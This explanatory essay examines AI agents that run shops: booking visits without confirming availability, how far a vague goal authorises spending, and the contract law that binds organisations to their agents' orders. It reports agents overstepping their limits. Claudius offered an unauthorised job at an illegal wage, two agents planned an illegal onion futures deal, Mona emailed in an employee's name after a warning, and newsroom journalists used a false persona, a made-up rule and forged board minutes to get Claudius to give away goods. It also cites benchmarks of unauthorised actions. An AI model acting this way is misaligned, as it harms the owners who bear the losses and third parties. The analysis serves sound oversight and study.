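The models were not good at picking out the questions that mattered. Three of them learned 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. The fourth asked hardly any questions. The test was harsher than an ordinary office because the operator answered only questions about a specific person or thing. An agent that asked "any other constraints?" got no information, whereas a colleague would probably mention being away on Sunday.

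### Why an agent might skip the check

Many agents may be unable to see people's calendars, but that does not explain Luna's booking, since Luna could reach Stamm and did. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that access is only part of the problem. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it from a tool.

Online forms may contribute to agents booking before they have confirmed availability. If a sign-up page requires an installation slot before it will accept the order, an agent has to either pick a time, which finishes the task, or abandon the page, ask someone and start again. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same agent forms with and without a compulsory slot.

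Another hypothesis is that the agent avoids asking staff because it would have to wait for a reply. Business Today reports that Mona wakes roughly every 30 minutes, deals with its tasks and then goes dormant, so a question to a barista would stay open until a later cycle, when the agent would have to pick up the task again. However, half an hour is not a long wait for a delivery several days away, and agents do not always avoid waiting. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from their simulation, GPT-4o mini often waited for the next day instead of trying to sell anything. The risk that the agent loses track of its question may be a greater problem than the wait.

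An agent might also skip a check because it has invented a fact that makes the check seem unnecessary. Claudius invented a conversation about staffing with "Sarah", but Anthropic does not report that this led to a missed visit. An invented fact does not seem to explain the router delivery either, because Luna's message to Stamm shows that Luna was not relying on an earlier confirmation.

Agents may also skip the check because they lose nothing by wasting someone's morning. *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark of incomplete tasks, notes that agents lack a robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, though it does not put a price on the user's time. People's time did have a price in some of Andon Labs' earlier trials. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that its staff would restock a vending machine at an agent's request "for a fee".

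Charging agents for wasted time may not be enough to make them confirm availability. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which one agent runs 20 vending machines and each restocking visit takes time and costs money, four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. That result covers the whole business, so it does not show how well the agents planned visits. A direct test would charge an agent for each wasted hour and measure whether it asked about availability more often.

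### The Sunday delivery, step by step

An organisation can give its agent a safer procedure without knowing which explanation is right. The agent can hold a slot, ask the person, wait until a deadline, and then confirm or release the slot. In this version of Luna's errand, AT&T's terms and all the dates except Sunday are invented. It is Tuesday, and AT&T allows free cancellation until five o'clock on Friday.

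1. Hold. The agent reserves Sunday at 8 a.m. and records the Friday cut-off. It also sets a reminder for noon on Thursday.
2. Ask. It writes to Stamm at once: "Can you be at the store on Sunday from 8 to 10 a.m. to let the AT&T technician in and set up the router? They can also come on Monday at 11. If I don't hear from you by noon on Thursday, I'll cancel Sunday."
3. Wait. The agent carries on with other work. It does not treat the visit as settled or tell anyone else that it is.
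4. Confirm or release. If Stamm says yes, the agent keeps the slot and saves her reply with the booking. If she says no or does not answer, it cancels and makes sure that the provider has acknowledged the cancellation.

Because the hold is already a commitment, the agent sets the reminder as soon as it takes the slot and stores the reminder outside the model's context window. The reminder's deadline is a day before the cancellation cut-off, because an agent that runs every 30 minutes could miss the last few minutes for cancelling, and a cancellation can fail.

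The message offers Monday as well because people often reject a plan without explaining what would work. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, and 43% of their replies to wrong plans left out the information the agent needed to fix the plan. The figure was only 7% when a language model played the operator, so an organisation that tests its agent with a simulated colleague may find that colleague unrealistically helpful. Offering a second slot makes it more likely that someone who replies "Sunday's no good" will add that Monday is fine.

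The organisation's booking software can act as a simple approval gate by keeping a slot provisional until the agent attaches the reply. The organisation should not rely on the agent to follow the steps in order.

A hold also prevents the supplier from selling the slot to another customer. The agent should hold one slot at a time and release it as soon as someone declines, even if the hold doesn't expire for another two days.

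### When the supplier offers no hold

Some suppliers take the order and the appointment in a single click and charge for any change. With these suppliers, the agent has to ask first. It can read the available slots without submitting the form and ask Stamm which ones she could manage. Two or three acceptable times are better than one, since a slot may be taken while she is answering. The agent then books one of those times or, if all of them are taken, asks her again.

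If the form shows no times until after payment, the agent can ask which mornings in the next two weeks would suit, or phone the supplier. It can also choose hours when the shop is already staffed. A rota is stronger evidence of availability than an empty calendar because the people on it have agreed to be at work. Somebody still has to tell them about the router.

The procedure is hardest to defend when there is one slot this week and the next is a month away, because the slot may be gone by the time Stamm replies. If missing the visit would cost a small fee and waiting would leave the shop unable to take card payments, a manager might reasonably book first and ask immediately afterwards. But the agent would be guessing that the visit can go ahead. If it is wrong, the technician loses a morning, and the fee may not cover the wasted journey. The organisation should decide in advance when that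 risk is acceptable and name a person who will step in if the guess is wrong.

### When nobody replies

A booking remains unconfirmed if nobody replies. In the router example, the agent could send Stamm one reminder on Wednesday evening and also ask one of the shop's employees. If neither has replied by noon on Thursday, it releases the slot. The shop then waits a few more days for its internet, which is annoying but usually cheaper than sending a technician to a locked shop.

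An agent could repeat this cycle indefinitely, holding and releasing a slot every week while the shop stays offline. After a second release, it should stop booking and tell the person responsible for the shop that the installation is stuck because nobody has agreed to be there. If the agent stopped without telling them, that person would think the installation was still being arranged.

For a burst pipe, the agent should send for the plumber rather than release the slot, and keep phoning people until someone with a key answers, because waiting until Thursday would cost far more than a wasted call-out. It can do this safely only if the organisation has already given it a list of keyholders who have agreed to take emergency calls. Their agreement covers a particular kind of visit, and they can withdraw it when they go on holiday, so the list needs a date and someone to keep it current.

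## What an instruction to run a business permits

An agent's permission is usually much vaguer than a keyholder's agreement to take emergency calls. In Project Vend, a vending trial at Anthropic's own office, Anthropic told the agent that it owned a vending machine and that its task was "to generate profits" by stocking popular products. Anthropic also told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that it should not order far more than the machine and its inventory could hold. These instructions do not mention staff, services or contracts, so whether the agent may hire a guard is open to interpretation.

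The question here is what the organisation meant to allow, not whether a supplier can hold it to the deal anyway (apparent authority).

### From a goal to a security contract

Suppose an agent with the instruction "run the shop at a profit" signs a contract with an alarm company. One can defend it like this:

1. The organisation gave the agent the goal of running the shop at a profit.
2. An alarm is an ordinary means to that goal.
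3. No rule forbade the agent to buy one.
4. Therefore, the agent had permission to sign.

The argument depends on the assumption that people who set a goal also permit the ordinary means of reaching it, unless they rule those means out. People usually read each other's instructions this way. An owner who asks a new manager to run the shop expects them to buy bin bags and would be annoyed if the manager phoned to ask first.

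But the same argument seems to permit much more than an alarm. Four invented commitments illustrate this: an alarm service that the shop can cancel in any month, a three-year alarm contract, a night guard on the payroll, and a bank loan to pay for better security.

An instruction to "run the shop at a profit" does not specify how long to pursue that goal or with what money. The monthly alarm service hardly raises the question, since it can end soon after the shop closes. The three-year contract makes sense only if the shop will last that long, which is a reasonable assumption for a business with a three-year lease, like Andon Market, but not for a Christmas pop-up. Hiring the guard also creates duties that would not simply end if the shop closed. An owner who hands over a budget has usually decided how much to risk, and taking out a loan changes that decision.

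The argument uses "ordinary" in two senses without separating them. An ordinary commitment can be one that shops commonly make, or one that someone in the agent's position commonly makes without asking. All four commitments are ordinary in the first sense, because shops employ guards and borrow from banks every day. But a shop manager who took out a loan in the owner's name without asking would be in serious trouble. Many managers can choose a shop assistant, but fewer can create a new post or sign a three-year contract. The argument depends on the second sense, and there is no settled custom yet about what AI agents decide alone. Anyone who applies the custom for human managers is guessing that owners trust AI agents equally.

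The absence of a rule is good evidence of consent only if the organisation would have written a rule had it objected. Suppose an owner is as likely to object to a purchase as not, and an owner who objects would have forbidden it in advance with probability q. If there is no rule, the chance that the owner objects is

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

If an owner is 50% likely to object to an action, the absence of a rule against it lowers that chance by an amount that depends on how likely an objecting owner was to write one. Most owners think of overspending, so that likelihood might be 90%, and the chance of an objection falls from 50% to 9%. Hardly anyone thinks of telling a shop agent not to borrow. If the likelihood is 10%, the chance of an objection falls only to 47%, so the missing rule is almost no evidence that the owner would accept a loan. Real owners are also far more likely than not to object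 to a loan, so 50% is too low a starting point.

The argument therefore works for the monthly alarm but not for the loan. It works for the three-year contract only if the organisation plainly expects the shop to last and lets its managers sign contracts of that length. It works for the guard only if the agent's job includes creating staff positions.

The same instruction can also permit different things depending on who writes it. Lichtenberg describes the premise of Andon Labs' first vending machine as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own", and the company later gave Luna and Mona much the same freedom. So it is hard to deny that Mona had permission to sign for three years of electricity. A dental practice that copies the prompt to avoid having to order gloves has probably permitted much less.

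### Whether people mean that much

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine being a shopper with a given history who had delegated a purchase to an agent. For each of 270 cases, several people judged the most the agent should do without checking: not buy, ask first, or buy.

In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, the product information settled their main worry, the price was normal and within their limit, and they could return the item. People allowed the agent to buy in only 26 of 63 judgments. In 33 they wanted it to ask first, and in 4 they did not want it to buy at all. The argument from a general goal would justify every one of these purchases, because the goal was clear, the purchase was ordinary and no rule forbade it.

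The study is small, and its participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the fifteen also co-wrote the paper. Participants allowed automatic purchases in 50% of judgments about hotels but only 25% of those about clothes, so permission depends heavily on what the agent is buying. A café owner may well care less about the choice of napkins than a shopper does about the choice of shoes. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that someone who delegates a goal has agreed in advance to every sensible purchase.

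Shimizu and colleagues gave sixteen language models a prompt explaining that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want interruptions unless necessary. When a participant had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39–87% of the time, depending on the model.

The shopping agents respected an explicit price limit, going ahead in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above the shopper's stated ceiling. Below the ceiling, price had almost no effect on their decisions under most wordings of the instruction. They were less reliable about purchases that the shopper could not undo. They held back from 92% of non-returnable clothing purchases under the most cautious wording, but from only 17% under the most permissive ("just buy the best match"). A three-year contract is also hard to undo, so an organisation that tells its agent to just get things done should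 not expect it to hold back because of the contract's length.

### Permitting only what is named

Under the rival rule, an agent may do only what the organisation has named. An agent following this rule would not take out a loan or hire a guard by mistake. However, Luna would have needed separate lines in its instructions for candles, granola and the router, and would have had to stop whenever the shop needed something nobody had foreseen.

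Shimizu and colleagues tested stricter instructions by turning each participant's answers into a short written policy, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and adding it to the models' prompt. Unauthorised purchases fell to 11–48%, but the models failed to make 36% of the purchases that the participant would have let them make alone, up from 15%. The researchers fitted each policy to the same cases they tested it on, so a policy that an owner writes in advance would probably prevent fewer unauthorised purchases and block more permitted ones.

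People are reluctant to write such policies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another first wrote a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

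Of the 140 rules this group wrote, 114 were "ask" rules. The group saw fewer requests for approval, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so loose rules were not the main reason. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

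A list of named permissions is not necessarily safer than a general goal. It is most useful where it can be short. An organisation can reserve decisions about loans, new jobs and long contracts for people in one sentence, and it loses little by doing so because these decisions are rare. A general permission is good enough for purchases like bin bags, which come up every week and where a mistake costs a few dollars.

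### A guard at $10 an hour

Agents can exceed their permission by misreading a vague instruction, breaking a clear one, or obeying someone who has no right to instruct them. These failures need different remedies. Clearer wording helps an agent that misreads its instructions, but it doesn't help one that ignores them, and it does little for one that obeys unauthorised people.

Project Vend's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, produced two examples of an agent filling the gaps in a vague instruction. In one, an employee reported that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. The agent, Claudius, first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it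 had no authorisation to employ people, Claudius replied that this "would need CEO approval anyway". The CEO was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic had installed to supervise Claudius.

The argument from a general goal would have justified this offer, since preventing theft protects profit, shops do employ guards, and the lines quoted above from the original prompt don't forbid it. Claudius lacked permission only because a vending machine operator does not ordinarily hire people on its own authority, and no sensible reading of an instruction includes permission to pay an illegal wage. The offer may also have broken a clear rule. Cash told Claudius at some point that all financial decisions required Cash's approval, but Anthropic does not report whether that message came before the job offer.

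The other example began when an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If onions had gone up to $0.80, the vending business would have owed the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

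A snack shop has no ordinary reason to bet on the price of onions, so reasoning from the general goal of running a business should have ruled out this plan even if it had been legal. Claudius's supervisor, Cash, was no help, because it ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Anthropic did limit the damage by withholding a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying anything. This safeguard does not cover job offers, which require only a message.

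Neither agent persisted after a person objected. But Mona broke a clear instruction when it sent a second email in an employee's name after a warning, and it is not obvious that rewording the original prompt would have prevented this.

### The newsroom that staged a coup

The best-known case of an agent obeying the wrong people happened at the Wall Street Journal, which Anthropic invited to test Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, described the test in an article republished by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists could talk to the agent on Slack, and many tried to break it.

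One reporter, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced two hours of free goods. Later, Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, made up a company rule, told Claudius it was violating the rule, and said it had to stop charging. It cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

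The purchases are a less clear case than the giveaways. According to *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog's repost of most of the article, Stern had to approve each purchase in this first version. If she approved the PlayStation, Claudius had permission to buy it, however foolish that was. But in the case of the giveaways, nobody with the right to do so had told Claudius to stop charging.

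For the second version, Anthropic switched to a newer model and added Seymour Cash as supervisor. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000 and could now place orders of up to $80 by itself. For a while, it refused to give discounts. Long then produced a document showing that the business existed partly for the "fun, joy and excitement" of the newspaper's staff, along with forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit.

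Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Cash told it not to act on them unless a board member confirmed the meeting, but after further discussion Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again. Cash had wanted one of four named colleagues to vouch for the meeting. The forged minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so if those were the same four, Cash was relying on the forged document to identify who could confirm it.

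A limit of $80 per order did not prevent this because giving away stock is not an order. Claudius needed to know who could change its instructions, and it could not have learned that by doubting one document. Anthropic's own staff had exploited the same gap on a smaller scale. During a vote on what to call the CEO agent, one of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius ended up announcing that Mihir was the actual CEO.

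Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius broke down in the newsroom because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's users get. The trial is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would succeed, because dozens of journalists were attacking the model at the company's invitation.

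### How often agents go too far

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured more systematically how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 simulated tasks in areas including shopping, travel, finance and office work. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. A run counts as exceeding permission if the agent takes any action on that list, even if it finishes the job and causes no harm. The test software does not block those actions, and the agent can put questions to a simulated user.

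The researchers ran four models in 24 configurations. Agents exceeded their permission in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Giving the models more time to reason made no overall difference. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not. That difference could be due to chance, so the agents were not clearly more cautious about harmful actions. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, which an owner who checks only whether the task was completed would miss.

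In 87 matched pairs, agents exceeded their permission in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious command or a forged approval. This suggests that most organisations should worry about the wording of their own instructions before they worry about forged approvals. The two groups do not quite match the three failures, however, because the test counts a persuasive person without authority as an everyday pressure.

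Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their permission less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because cautious agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within their permission. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent asked the user something and also took an unauthorised action, it asked only after taking the action.

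These tasks lasted only about five minutes, and the overall rate of 19.2% combines purchases with deleted files and unwanted messages. The rate therefore does not show how likely an agent is to sign an unwanted contract.

Developers also publish their own measurements, and some are much more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its new flagship model, is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take damaging actions such as unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office settings. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to Astra's launch page, Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases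 Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also disclosed failures of this kind, including emails sent without authorisation.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is unimpressed by the perfect score. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes him as saying that he does "not find it encouraging" to see specific kinds of misbehaviour drop from a high rate to about zero. His doubt is reasonable because a developer can train away a known failure and leave similar ones in place. A model that stays within its target on an impossible task might still sign a three-year alarm contract because nobody told it not to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

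## When the organisation is bound in law

An agent that exceeds its permission can still leave the organisation with a valid contract, because the supplier usually sees only the order, not the agent's instructions. In a hypothetical case, a bookshop owner in Ohio tells her agent to keep the shop running and never to sign a contract longer than a month. The agent fills in an alarm company's online form and signs up for 36 months of monitoring at $90 a month, or $3,240 in total. The owner finds out when an installer phones. She never wanted an alarm, and she wants to know whether she has to pay for it.

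### A contract that nobody read

Contract law mostly disregards what a party privately wanted and looks at what the other side could reasonably conclude from that party's words and conduct. The form sent to the alarm company had the shop's name and card number and a ticked box beside the alarm company's terms, which most sellers would take as acceptance. The owner can object that no person at the shop decided anything, but US law already addresses that objection.

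The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Section 14 covers contracts between two electronic agents and between an electronic agent and a person. The Commissioners explained in their notes that when nobody reviews the deal, people supply the human intention by programming a machine and putting it to use. Massachusetts' enacted version, the Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, follows section 14 almost word for word.

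The Commissioners assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But they thought software might learn to act autonomously during the Act's lifetime, and left courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" to include such software. The owner is therefore unlikely to succeed in arguing that a language model is too unpredictable to qualify as one.

New York is the only state without UETA, as Proskauer notes, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies there too. Under that Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2011). Its definition of an electronic agent, quoted in FindLaw's *The New Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, covers programs that act without a person's review "at the time of the action or response", so an agent still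 meets the definition if its owner reads its log the next morning.

However, the E-SIGN rule applies only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, which is the owner's main question, so the answer depends on other law.

### Whose order it was

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and a supplier can prove this in any manner. The Commissioners count what an electronic agent does as the act of the person who uses it. In one of their examples, a person programs a computer to order goods when it receives stock information within particular parameters, and the purchase order is attributed to that person even though nobody typed it.

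A court would probably treat the order as the bookshop's. The owner might base a defence on the word "parameters", since her agent was supposed to keep to one month. But that limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so the agent could exceed it, while the program in the example could not order outside its settings. The Commissioners' general rule also makes whoever employs a tool responsible for its results.

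She would have a much better case if a thief had stolen the shop's password and ordered the alarm, because neither she nor her agent would have placed the order.

Under section 9, the effect of an order attributed to the organisation still depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and the rest of contract law.

### Errors that a party can undo

Section 10 of UETA lets people escape some errors, but it gives little help to an organisation whose agent made the error. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an ordering page that offers no chance to correct the figure. She can avoid the order if she promptly reports the mistake, returns the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them. The rule protects only a human being who errs while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The Commissioners call an error by the electronic agent itself a system error,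 and usually leave it to the ordinary law of mistake.

The rule can also work against the organisation that runs the agent. If a self-employed locksmith, replying by email to the bookshop's agent, types $45 when he means $450, and the agent accepts at once without giving him a chance to correct the price, he may be able to avoid the deal. The Commissioners wanted the rule to put this pressure on anyone who uses an electronic agent, and they suggested adding a confirmation step. An agent that buys from sole traders should repeat the price and wait for the seller to confirm it.

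An organisation can protect itself better by agreeing a checking procedure with its regular suppliers. If the alarm company had agreed to phone the bookshop's owner about any order above $1,000 and then skipped the call, section 10 might let the shop avoid an erroneous order that the call would have caught. The shop must have followed its own part of the procedure. This part of the rule covers both machine and human errors, but an agent that deliberately chose the longest plan may not have made an "error" in the section's sense. A shop that signs up on a public website has no agreed checking procedure with the seller.

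### The United Nations model law

The United Nations also has a model law for contracts made by software, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Its trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the text in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to member states that December, but it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", which fits language models because they can respond differently to the same request.

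The text and its official guide, which UNCITRAL (2025) published together, take much the same approach as UETA. A contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. Two businesses can agree on their own procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. Otherwise, the action is treated as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised them. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited from the action. All three point to the bookshop rather than the company that developed its agent.

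Article 8 adds an optional escape for unexpected actions. The alarm company could not rely on the order if two conditions held:

- the owner could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it; and
- the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

The owner would never have agreed to 36 months, which helps her with the first condition. But that condition depends on what she could reasonably have expected, and published tests, such as the one by Zhang, Li and colleagues, now show agents exceeding their instructions quite often. As this becomes better known, businesses will find it harder to call an overreach unforeseeable. She would almost certainly fail on the second condition, because the order looked like any other.

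Businesses can also write their own rules on unexpected actions into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard wording, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### A tool or a legal agent

Deborah DeMott, a law professor, argues that an AI agent is an instrument of the person who deploys it and not a legal agent at all. Her view carries weight because she was the sole Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's standard account of US agency law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's forthcoming article and sets out its reasoning:

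1. Agency is a continuing relationship, based on consent, between two persons.
2. A legal agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses, so it needs assets of its own.
3. Software is not a person and has no legal capacity, however complex or independent it is.
4. So an AI agent cannot be a legal agent.

On this view, the alarm order is the bookshop's order, and the owner's one-month limit doesn't change what the shop owes the alarm company. Likewise, if a thermostat sticks and the heating runs all night, the shop still owes the supplier for the gas, whatever setting the owner intended.

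Other scholars make more use of agency law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it with the economics of principals and agents to analyse the problems that AI agents raise. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that lawyers and computer scientists both have to deal with instructions that leave too much unspecified. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design can restrain an AI agent in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human agent. Much of this work concerns how an owner should control an agent, so one can accept it and still agree with DeMott about the alarm order.

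A court that did apply agency law by analogy would have three ways to hold the shop to the contract.

**Actual authority** comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. It covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including ordinary steps towards a task. The bookshop's agent had no actual authority to sign for three years because the owner had expressly ruled it out.

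**Apparent authority** depends instead on the alarm company's reasonable belief that the agent may sign, which must come from something the shop did. A letter to suppliers would count, and so might a history of paying for orders from the same address without complaint. The agent's own assurance is not enough.

**Ratification** happens after the agent has made the contract. If the owner learns the important facts and then accepts the contract, in words or through her conduct, the law treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. Letting the installer in and using the alarm for two months would probably be enough. She could not keep a free first month and reject the other 35, because ratification covers the whole contract. An owner who wants to dispute an agent's contract should therefore object promptly and stop using the service.

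Automatic payments complicate ratification because the agent might pay the second invoice before the owner has heard of the contract. An agent should not be able to ratify its own unauthorised contract by paying for it, and the requirement that the principal know the facts should prevent this. However, once the owner has read the bank statement, further payments start to look like consent.

### "It exceeded its instructions"

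The two approaches usually lead to the same result. The table shows the result under each approach for variations on the bookshop's contract. In all but the first variation, the owner had set the one-month limit.

| What happened | The agent is a tool | Agency law by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had allowed three-year contracts | The contract binds the shop | It binds the shop through actual authority |
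| The shop had told the alarm company to accept orders from this address | It binds the shop | It binds the shop through apparent authority |
| The agent wrote from an email account it had opened itself, and the alarm company had never dealt with the shop | It probably binds the shop | It probably does not, unless the owner ratifies it |
| The alarm company knew about the one-month limit | It probably does not bind the shop, because the company could not reasonably take the order as the shop's consent | It does not bind the shop |
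| The owner found out and kept using the alarm | It already bound the shop | It binds the shop through ratification, if nothing bound it before |

The third row contains the main disagreement. If the law treats the agent as a tool, "it exceeded its instructions" is not a defence by itself, and the owner has to find some other fault in the contract. Under agency law, the same argument can succeed, as long as the shop did nothing to make the agent look authorised.

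Letting the owner out of the contract would be hard on the alarm company. When a human agent signs without authority, the supplier can usually sue that person for claiming to have it. An AI agent has no money, so the company would bear a loss that the owner could have prevented with a better limit. This seems a good reason to prefer DeMott's approach, at least for sales through a website where the supplier cannot easily ask who is ordering.

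The argument is weaker when the supplier had reason to be suspicious and time to check by phone. A company that accepts a three-year order from an unfamiliar email account takes a risk even when the buyer is human, and has long been expected in law to take some care.

DeMott does not reject agency law entirely. She thinks apparent authority could supply an "anchor point" for liability when somebody presents a tool to outsiders as able to act. Mik doubts this is needed, because if the agent is a tool, its user is responsible anyway. She also doubts it would fit, because apparent authority requires the supplier to perceive both an agent and a principal, and a supplier dealing with a company's shopping bot may see only the company.

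Mik's doubt is persuasive for the bookshop's web form, which contained only the shop's details, but less so for an agent like Andon Labs' Mona, which writes to suppliers under its own name. A wholesaler who receives its emails may well wonder what Mona is allowed to sign.

A principal is usually taken to know the relevant facts that its agent knows, and treating software as a legal agent would extend this rule to software. If the alarm company emailed a warning about automatic renewal and only the software read it, the owner might be treated as though she had read it herself. DeMott suggests that this doctrine could simplify litigation, while Mik warns against applying it to whatever a neural network has stored in its weights. An email is a simpler case because, under section 15 of UETA, the shop has received a message once it reaches the system the shop uses for such messages, even if no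 person knows it is there.

### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an AI system's words. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

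British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the argument. It considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for all the information there. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to blame its software, but it is a poor precedent for the alarm contract. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which compensates someone who relied on careless information, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. The chatbot was advising a consumer for the seller, whereas the bookshop's agent was buying from a business. To recover its $3,240, the alarm company would have to prove a contract,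 and *Moffatt* would mainly help it rebut a claim that the agent was separate from the bookshop.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, is closer in one respect, because computer programs made the contracts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange's software stopped receiving outside market prices. The exchange then began automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, by buying the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf with bitcoin.

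B2C2's programmer had set the program's fallback price at ten bitcoin per ether for when market information was missing. The sales went through at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. At common law in Singapore, this could cancel the contracts only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge in the relevant sense, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, without knowing that anyone would pay it by mistake. The majority also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2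 by reversing them.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should not give B2C2 a windfall merely because no human was watching.

The case supports the view that a bargain between programs can bind people who would never have approved it. But the programs in that case were deterministic, doing exactly what their programmer had written, and the court looked at what the programmer knew. That approach is hard to apply to a language model. The engineers who trained the bookshop's agent have never heard of the alarm company, and the owner wrote only a few sentences of instructions. If the alarm company's sales system also ran on a language model, it would be hard to name anyone whose knowledge the court should examine.

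### Mistake, and suppliers who should have known

In the United States, a party can sometimes avoid a contract if it alone was mistaken. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and make a material difference, and the party must not have borne the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

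The bookshop's owner would struggle with nearly all of this. She held no false belief about the alarm contract, because she did not know it existed. The agent may have interpreted the terms correctly and signed despite its limit. The alarm company could also argue that someone who lets software sign contracts unsupervised accepts the risk of a bad one.

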